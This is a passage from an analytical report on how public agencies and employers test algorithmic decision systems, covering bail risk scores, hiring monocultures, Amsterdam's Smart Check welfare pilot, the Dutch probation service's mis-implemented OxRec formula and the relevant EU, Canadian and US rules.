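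Grove and colleagues' average covers procedures that researchers had compared with experts. Nobody had made that comparison for Robodebt's averaging or ETS's voice recognition on the English test. Using the 136 studies to defend them is like expecting an untried drug to work because approved drugs do. Tested systems also have a mixed record. A study cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail score that many American courts use, produced more false positives than the judges did. Most courts use simple scores of this kind, whereas the impressive bail simulation used a model that researchers had built for their study.

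The simulation also assumed that judges would follow the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomised trial of a risk score, the PSA, in a real court, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the score followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who had not seen it. In Virginia, a sentencing tool influenced judges less as the years passed, and when judges departed from its advice, they tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

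Judges may also use a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it protected judges from blame if the defendant reoffended. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to jail high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual habits. Defendants' misconduct changed little.

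An agency could get the simulated gains by forbidding staff to override the system. Angelova and colleagues' estimates suggest that this would reduce misconduct in the city they studied. But it would also prevent the best judges from overriding the system, and in Allegheny County it would have stopped hotline staff from helping children whose scores a software fault had lowered. A ban makes sense only where someone has shown that overrides do more harm than good.

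#### Who gets the remaining errors

Better average decisions can still leave some people worse off. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, before and after *post-training*, the stage that turns a program for predicting text into a useful assistant. Post-training made the models better at choosing the applicant whose skills and experience fitted the job. It also made them 3.6% less likely to pick older applicants, and the share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

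Some of that rise is probably an improvement, since better models should agree about weak applicants. But the share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% between demographic groups, and merit cannot explain that gap because the profiles were identical except for names and graduation dates. An older applicant would also have trouble challenging the gap, because she would see only her own rejections.

Averages can hide such patterns from regulators too. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined about four million real applications screened by pymetrics, a company that scores people on how they play online games. Its software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants overall, a gap small enough to pass the usual American test for discrimination. But when each job was examined separately, the software failed that test for Black applicants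 in 10.6% of the jobs the researchers could assess.

In medicine, switching from people to AI can change which patients the errors affect. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 breast cancers on which the two disagreed. The cancers that AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, and those that people missed had a median of 21 mm. Missing the smaller ones may well be less dangerous, but 26 cases are too few to be sure. Each reader's average accuracy would not show this difference.

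### The same error, many times over

A person and a machine can make the same number of errors but distribute them very differently. A caseworker who distrusts part-time workers can mistreat only the people whose files he handles, while a formula with the same bias can score all 200,000 of the agency's claimants overnight. HMRC's flawed checks reached more families in about three months than Australian officers used to review in a year before Robodebt.

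A single fault in a machine is easier to repair than the separate prejudices of a hundred people, if someone notices it. But human errors can also spread through an institution, as they did when Dutch officials assumed that 80% of parents in some groups were fraudsters.

Institutions can also share errors. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of qualified people. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one system that gives them the same answer about each applicant, the chance is one in ten.

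Human employers' decisions are not fully independent either, because employers may share a prejudice, for example against gaps in a CV. Suppose that 5% of qualified applicants have such a gap and each employer wrongly rejects half of them. If the overall error rate stays at 10%, each employer wrongly rejects about 7.9% of the other qualified applicants.

| | Independent employers | Employers with a shared prejudice | One shared system |
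|---|---|---|---|
| **Average wrong rejections per applicant** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Chance of at least one** | 65% | 58% | 10% |
| **Chance of ten out of ten** | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 |

The shared system leaves most applicants better off, since 90% of them are never wrongly rejected, but the other 10% are wrongly rejected every time. The table also shows that one in ten billion is an unrealistic standard for human employers. Even when they share a prejudice, though, they are far less likely than a shared system to shut someone out completely.

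This can happen even when employers buy different products. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposed that systems built from the same training data or the same underlying model would tend to reject the same people. In simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), applicants were somewhat more likely to get no interviews when all firms used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when firms picked models at random.

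In the pymetrics data, the software rejected about 42% of applications. Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were rejected for all of them, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If every decision had been independent and every job equally strict, those figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results on file for 330 days, so one bad session could count against her at several companies.

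Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the rejections were wrong, and unsuitable applicants should fail more often than chance predicts. They contrast pymetrics with an earlier experiment in which 108 large firms received 83,000 invented CVs and rejected them in a pattern that matched independent decisions. But those CVs were designed to be about equally attractive, so there were few weak applicants whom all the firms would reject. The contrast probably exaggerates how independent ordinary employers' decisions are.

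#### The number of jobs stays the same

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) offers a good reply to the worry about shared systems. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though sharing an algorithm changes which ten. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate, the next hires the runner-up, and so on. It may also be easier to check one ranking for discrimination than ninety.

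Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared system wastes information. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) showed that sharing a system can make hiring decisions worse even when nothing unexpected happens, because a second employer judging independently can spot a good candidate the first underrated. Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many algorithms into one, but doubt whether this is practical.

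Their reply works for jobs because the number of places is fixed, but most of the decisions in this report have no such limit. When an agency stops Pell's benefit, no other claimant receives it. If the tax authority, her council and her bank all bought the same fraud score, one mistake in it could cost her money three times, and nobody else would gain. Even in hiring, a shared system could leave the same ten people without work every year, whereas different systems might leave out different people.

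### The comparison that would decide it

Defenders of these systems have shown that experts make many avoidable errors, and that some tested tools, like the one in Swedish breast screening, improve on experts working alone. This does not give Pell's agency a reason to trust a score it has never tested. Critics have shown that gains can disappear in use and that shared errors can concentrate on a few people, but they have not shown that Pell would be safer with a caseworker acting on a hunch.

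To find out, the agency could randomly divide new claims between caseworkers who see the score and caseworkers who don't. It would then establish the facts in a sample of claims from both groups, including claims that nobody flagged. If both groups suspended the same number of people, the agency could see which group made more mistakes and who was harmed by them. If the numbers differed, it would have to weigh wrongful suspensions against missed overpayments, as in the threshold rule.

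The right comparison is with what the institution would do without the system. Robodebt replaced manual reviews, and nobody measured how often those were wrong, but the officers at least looked for people's actual fortnightly income. HMRC's pilot found error more often than its other checks did, so the useful comparison is between acting on the travel data at once and checking payroll records first. A face search should be compared with an investigation that doesn't use one, in which some offenders would stay unidentified but Angela Lipps would not have been arrested.

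Arkansas could not choose between nurses and the formula based on accuracy, because there was no correct number of care hours to measure either against. The state could still have checked how differently nurses treated people with similar needs, compared how many people became ill or went without food under each method, and asked whether anyone could explain the result to Tammy Dobbs.

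## What does proper checking involve, and does it protect people?

Ruth Pell's agency could find out how often its flags are wrong by checking a few hundred of them before it acts on any. Most of this checking is ordinary casework, such as asking for payslips and calling employers.

### A test the agency could run

The agency should first write down a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "At least 90% of the claimants who score above 80 have under-declared their income." This is testable because it specifies the people, the score cutoff and the fact in dispute, whereas "The system is accurate" is too vague to test. The 90% minimum comes from the threshold rule, as applied in the earlier example of stopping Pell's housing benefit.

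Next, the agency runs the system on its own current claims without showing caseworkers the scores, so nobody loses money because of them. The agency then picks flagged and unflagged claims at random, mixes the files together and gives them to investigators who cannot see the scores either. An investigator who knew that Pell had scored 87 might treat a missing payslip as proof of guilt. The investigators have to pursue every file in the sample, and the agency should report separately any that they cannot resolve. If it counted only the files that were easy to close, its results could be badly misleading, as HMRC's early results on child benefit were.

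Suppose investigators check 300 random flags and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below about 1%. When a check finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases checked gives a rough upper limit on the error rate.

If they find 60 errors, the estimated error rate is 20%. The margin on either side, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is

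1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the error rate in the sample and n is the number of cases. Here it comes to 4.5 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many checks. The total number of flags hardly matters, so 300 checks are nearly as informative about 300,000 flags as about 3,000.

The agency must also decide in advance which result would make it stop. If it can tolerate errors in at most 10% of flags, it might go ahead only if it finds 20 or fewer errors in 300 flags. A system with a true error rate of 10% would pass that test only about 3% of the time. If managers choose the limit after seeing the results, they will be tempted to choose one the system has already met.

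Unflagged claims need a larger sample because errors among them are rarer. In the earlier example of a million claimants, the system missed 1,000 ineligible people among 932,000 unflagged ones. A random sample of 300 would probably include none of the 1,000. The agency could conclude only that the system had missed fewer than about 9,300 people, compared with the 19,000 it caught. It can learn more by sampling extra cases just below the threshold, where misses are more likely, and adjusting for the number of claimants in each score range.

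Comparing groups also takes more checks. If 30 of the 300 flags belong to part-time workers and six of those are wrong, their error rate is 20%, give or take 14 points. The agency would do better to check 300 flags from each group it is worried about. Even then, a gap of less than about six points between two groups' error rates could be chance.

A test like this is cheap compared with the harm it can prevent. In HMRC's first child benefit rollout, about 60% of the claimants turned out to be eligible. Checking 300 of them at random would have measured that error rate to within six percentage points. At two hours per check and £50 an hour, this would have cost £30,000. Four weeks of missed payments to about 14,400 eligible families comes to roughly £1.5 million, even if each had only one child.

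The agency should repeat the test on a schedule and after any change in its data, staff or process. HMRC changed all three between its pilot and its first rollout, so the pilot's results no longer applied. Its second rollout is capped at 50 new enquiries a week, which at least limits how many people a new mistake can affect.

#### When nobody knows the right answer

Some outputs take years to check. If a formula predicts whether a person will commit another crime within two years, the institution has to wait two years to see whether the prediction was right. It can then test the formula's *calibration*, meaning whether predicted risks match what happened. If the formula is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 people given a 20% risk will have reoffended.

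Other outputs, such as the number of care hours a disabled person needs, have no settled right answer. An institution can have two assessors judge the same cases separately and measure how often they agree. If they often disagree, an accuracy figure based on one assessor's judgements means little. The institution can still work out some cases by hand to check that the software follows its own rules. This check would have caught some of the coding errors in Arkansas's care formula.

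### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam followed much of this procedure. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a machine learning model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers were already selecting them, and more than half of the resulting investigations found no wrongdoing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

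The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and limited it to 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

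The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, did not. Its objections led the city to drop age and several other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for the whole experiment to end. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate". The city could answer that Smart Check looked for significant mistakes as well as fraud, and that caseworkers already screened every applicant.

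#### The silent test

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants, and had experts reinvestigate the applications it flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also biased against men. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way, which few institutions do, and found that they tended to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

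Whether a model counts as biased depends on which rate people compare. Lighthouse gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged, out of all applicants** | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| **Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants** | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| **Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate** | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| **Wrong flags, out of all flags** | 39.6% | 33.3% |

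The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread needless investigations evenly.

It could not have equalised every measure. The second measure equals the third multiplied by the share of applicants with nothing to investigate. Going by the table, this share was about 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for the others, so the two measures could not both be equal across the groups unless the model made no false flags. Those shares also depend on what investigators considered worth investigating, which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. A more accurate model could narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse goes too far in arguing that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

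To correct the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. When they tested the model again, the gap between the two groups had almost disappeared. But the model had become more biased against full-time parents, a group the developers had not adjusted for.

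#### The live pilot

From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications, and its flags now led to real investigations. The bias reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also failed at its main task, because investigations rose while the chance that one would find a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in late November.

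The extra investigations probably came from the training data. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of recipients, so the model greatly overestimated how many people needed investigating. A higher threshold for flagging people would have reduced the number of extra investigations. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, though chance may account for some of it, since three months of applications might include few wrongly flagged people from each group.

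The pilot's results are harder to interpret because the model replaced the caseworkers completely, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications. It could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers. Lighthouse's analysis is also weaker because the city ran the calculations itself, as privacy law prevented it from releasing individual records. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

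People who followed the project disagreed about what it showed. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, saw "very fundamental [and] unfixable problems" in using such a model on real people. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city had taken a scientific approach and meant to "see if it was going to work". According to a page on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the pilot succeeded on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. Lighthouse's figures are hard to reconcile with that claim of success, though political doubts may well have contributed to the decision.

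The testing protected people. The original model's bias hurt nobody because it appeared in a silent test, and the corrected model's faults affected three months of applicants instead of several years of them. But a better result would not have answered the Participation Council's objection to scoring all applicants to find a few.

### Two formulas swapped for seven years

The Dutch probation service advises prosecutors and judges on suspects and offenders. Since 2018 its staff have had to use OxRec, a formula from Oxford University that estimates a person's risk of reoffending from 13 facts, such as age, sex and drug misuse. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), concludes that the service had never applied it correctly.

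The service's software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and vice versa. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571. Other faults were deliberate. The service left out serious mental illness by treating everyone as if they had none. It left out migration background by giving everyone 30.75% of the extra risk that the original formula assigned to migrants, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners used to develop that formula had been migrants.

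The inspectorate simulated the effect of these faults by running through every possible combination of answers. For general reoffending, the software gave the wrong risk category in about 21% of cases, with 14.4% too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, it was wrong in about 6%. Some combinations of answers are much more common than others, so the share of real people with a wrong category may be higher or lower.

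The swap went unnoticed because nobody checked for it. Before the launch, researchers had validated OxRec on Dutch offenders and found that it ranked them less accurately than Swedish ones. But that study tested the published formula, and the fault was in the service's own software. Working out one prisoner's score by hand would probably have exposed it. A calibration check might have too, and the service had been collecting data for one since 2018. No single person or committee was responsible for maintaining the system.

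The service relied on its staff's judgement as a safeguard, but trainers told staff in a podcast that their judgement without OxRec was as reliable as tossing a coin. Staff's conclusions matched OxRec's output 78% of the time. The OxRec score appeared automatically in every report, and the inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that mentioned it.

The service had also dismissed a 2020 warning from the law professor Gijs van Dijck that OxRec's neighbourhood score could stand in for ethnicity and so lead to discrimination. It replied that the score changed the predicted risk by only 0 to 2% on average. The inspectorate treated this small effect as an argument against using the score, because Dutch human rights standards allow such a variable only if it substantially improves the predictions, and one with so little effect probably does not.

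The inspectorate told the service's managers about its first findings in July 2025. The managers corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on February 12, 2026, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026). A second colleague may now review the advice instead. The service wants to bring OxRec back once it has fixed the faults, but nobody has shown whether the service's advice is better or worse without OxRec.

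The ministry says it is impossible to tell whether the errors changed anyone's advice or sentence, because nobody can know what a probation officer would have thought if the score had been right. That is true, but if the service has kept the answers its staff entered, it could still recalculate the scores and tell people whose category was wrong. They or their lawyers could then judge whether the error had mattered.

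### How faults come to light

Amsterdam found faults in its model by testing it, and an inspectorate found faults in OxRec after getting access to the code. Finding faults in these ways is unusual among the cases that become public. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with at least one organisation abandoning the system. Typically, someone outside the organisation discovered the system or its effects, others gathered evidence, and publicity forced the owner to respond.

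Secrecy was often the first obstacle. Pittsburgh had been testing a predictive policing system for more than a year before a public report revealed it. Students at Carnegie Mellon University then used a public records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities affected. In Missouri, legal aid organisations examined a proposed care formula before it could harm patients. They worked with researchers and home care nurses to fill in assessments for 1,200 patients and estimate how the formula would affect them.

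Press coverage could bring quick results. Oregon had spent four years piloting a system that predicted child maltreatment, and it decided to stop two weeks after an Associated Press story. Court cases took years, and the lawyers who challenged Idaho's care formula spent about 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts. Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, but usually after public criticism, and few explained why.

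Abandoning a system seldom helped the people it had already harmed, because its owners usually did not revisit earlier decisions. Britain was an exception in 2020, when it replaced school exam grades assigned by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care its formula had cut, but nothing to hundreds of others.

The study by Johnson and colleagues shows how much work outsiders have to do when internal testing fails, but not what share of faults internal testing catches. They chose cases with enough public material to study, so an organisation that quietly tests a product and decides not to buy it would not appear among them.

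### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act classes many of the systems in this report as *high-risk*, including those that help decide who gets public benefits, jobs, university places or credit. It puts most of the testing duties on *providers*, the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. Providers must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, document how it works, ensure it keeps logs and declare how accurate it is. Institutions that use the system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and suspend its use if it appears to endanger people's health, safety or rights. Public bodies must also assess its likely effect on fundamental rights before they start using it.

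These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 for many systems they already use, including OxRec, according to the inspectorate. Without an inspection, the probation service could have used the wrong formula for 12 years before these duties applied.

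The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. It also does not clearly require an institution to establish the facts in a random sample of its own cases, which is what Pell's agency most needs to do. A conscientious agency could interpret the duty to monitor as including this check, but another might watch only for problems mentioned in the provider's instructions.

It is also unclear which formulas count as AI. The probation service thought OxRec did not count because it does not keep learning from new data. The inspectorate disagrees, because the Act's definition does not require continuous learning. But it accepts that three points-based formulas for sexual offenders fall outside the Act because people devised their rules. On that reading, the Act would probably not cover a rule like Robodebt's division by 26. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, Bijlsma, Bex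 and colleagues use the OxRec case to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids that problem. It covers any technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in federal administrative decisions, including systems that follow simple rules. A department answers a questionnaire that places its system at one of four impact levels, and publishes the result. The department must test its data for unintended bias before launch, monitor outcomes, explain decisions and offer a way to challenge them. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision.

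A weakness of the questionnaire is that a department might avoid one safeguard by describing others. A department that reports enough safeguards gets 15% taken off its impact score. A system that scored 55% would then fall below 50%, into the second level, where a person no longer has to make the final decision.

The US rules for high-impact AI, which the White House budget office issued in 2025, require federal agencies to test a system before using it, in a way that reflects the conditions they expect in real use. Even if the vendor will not reveal its code or data, the agency must find another way to test the system, such as submitting cases and observing the outputs. But a senior AI official in each agency can waive the requirements, and the rules do not bind states, cities or private companies, which run many of the systems that have hurt people.

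#### Paperwork and testing

Compliance with existing duties has been patchy. In the 2025 US inventories, federal agencies reported established testing for few of their high-impact uses. EU data protection law required the Dutch probation service to write a privacy impact assessment for its risk formulas. The service's assessment covered its whole advice process and did not mention algorithms.

The Dutch benefits agency Dienst Toeslagen has likewise kept using an algorithm despite official criticism. Since 2022 it has used the algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them help. In May 2025 the national Court of Audit warned that fraud investigators could read the notes that advisers took while helping these parents. In December 2026 the agency was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register, according to Dagblad010's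 *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). More than 1,800 parents had accepted help by June 2024, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. Switching it off would therefore also do harm, and closing the notes to fraud investigators would be a better remedy.

Critics object that duties like these encourage institutions to produce documents instead of evidence. The Dutch cases support this objection. OxRec's formula was public, and every probation report disclosed its score, but neither disclosure revealed that the software was using the wrong version. In Amsterdam, three reviewing bodies approved Smart Check before anyone knew how it would perform. Its faults appeared only when people investigated flagged applications and counted the mistakes.

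Documents still help outsiders check a system. The inspectorate could date the OxRec fault to 2018 because the service had kept its old code and design documents, and Lighthouse could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam released its own. A public register would be more useful if each entry listed how many randomly chosen flags the institution had checked, how many were wrong, and how many errors would make it stop using the system.
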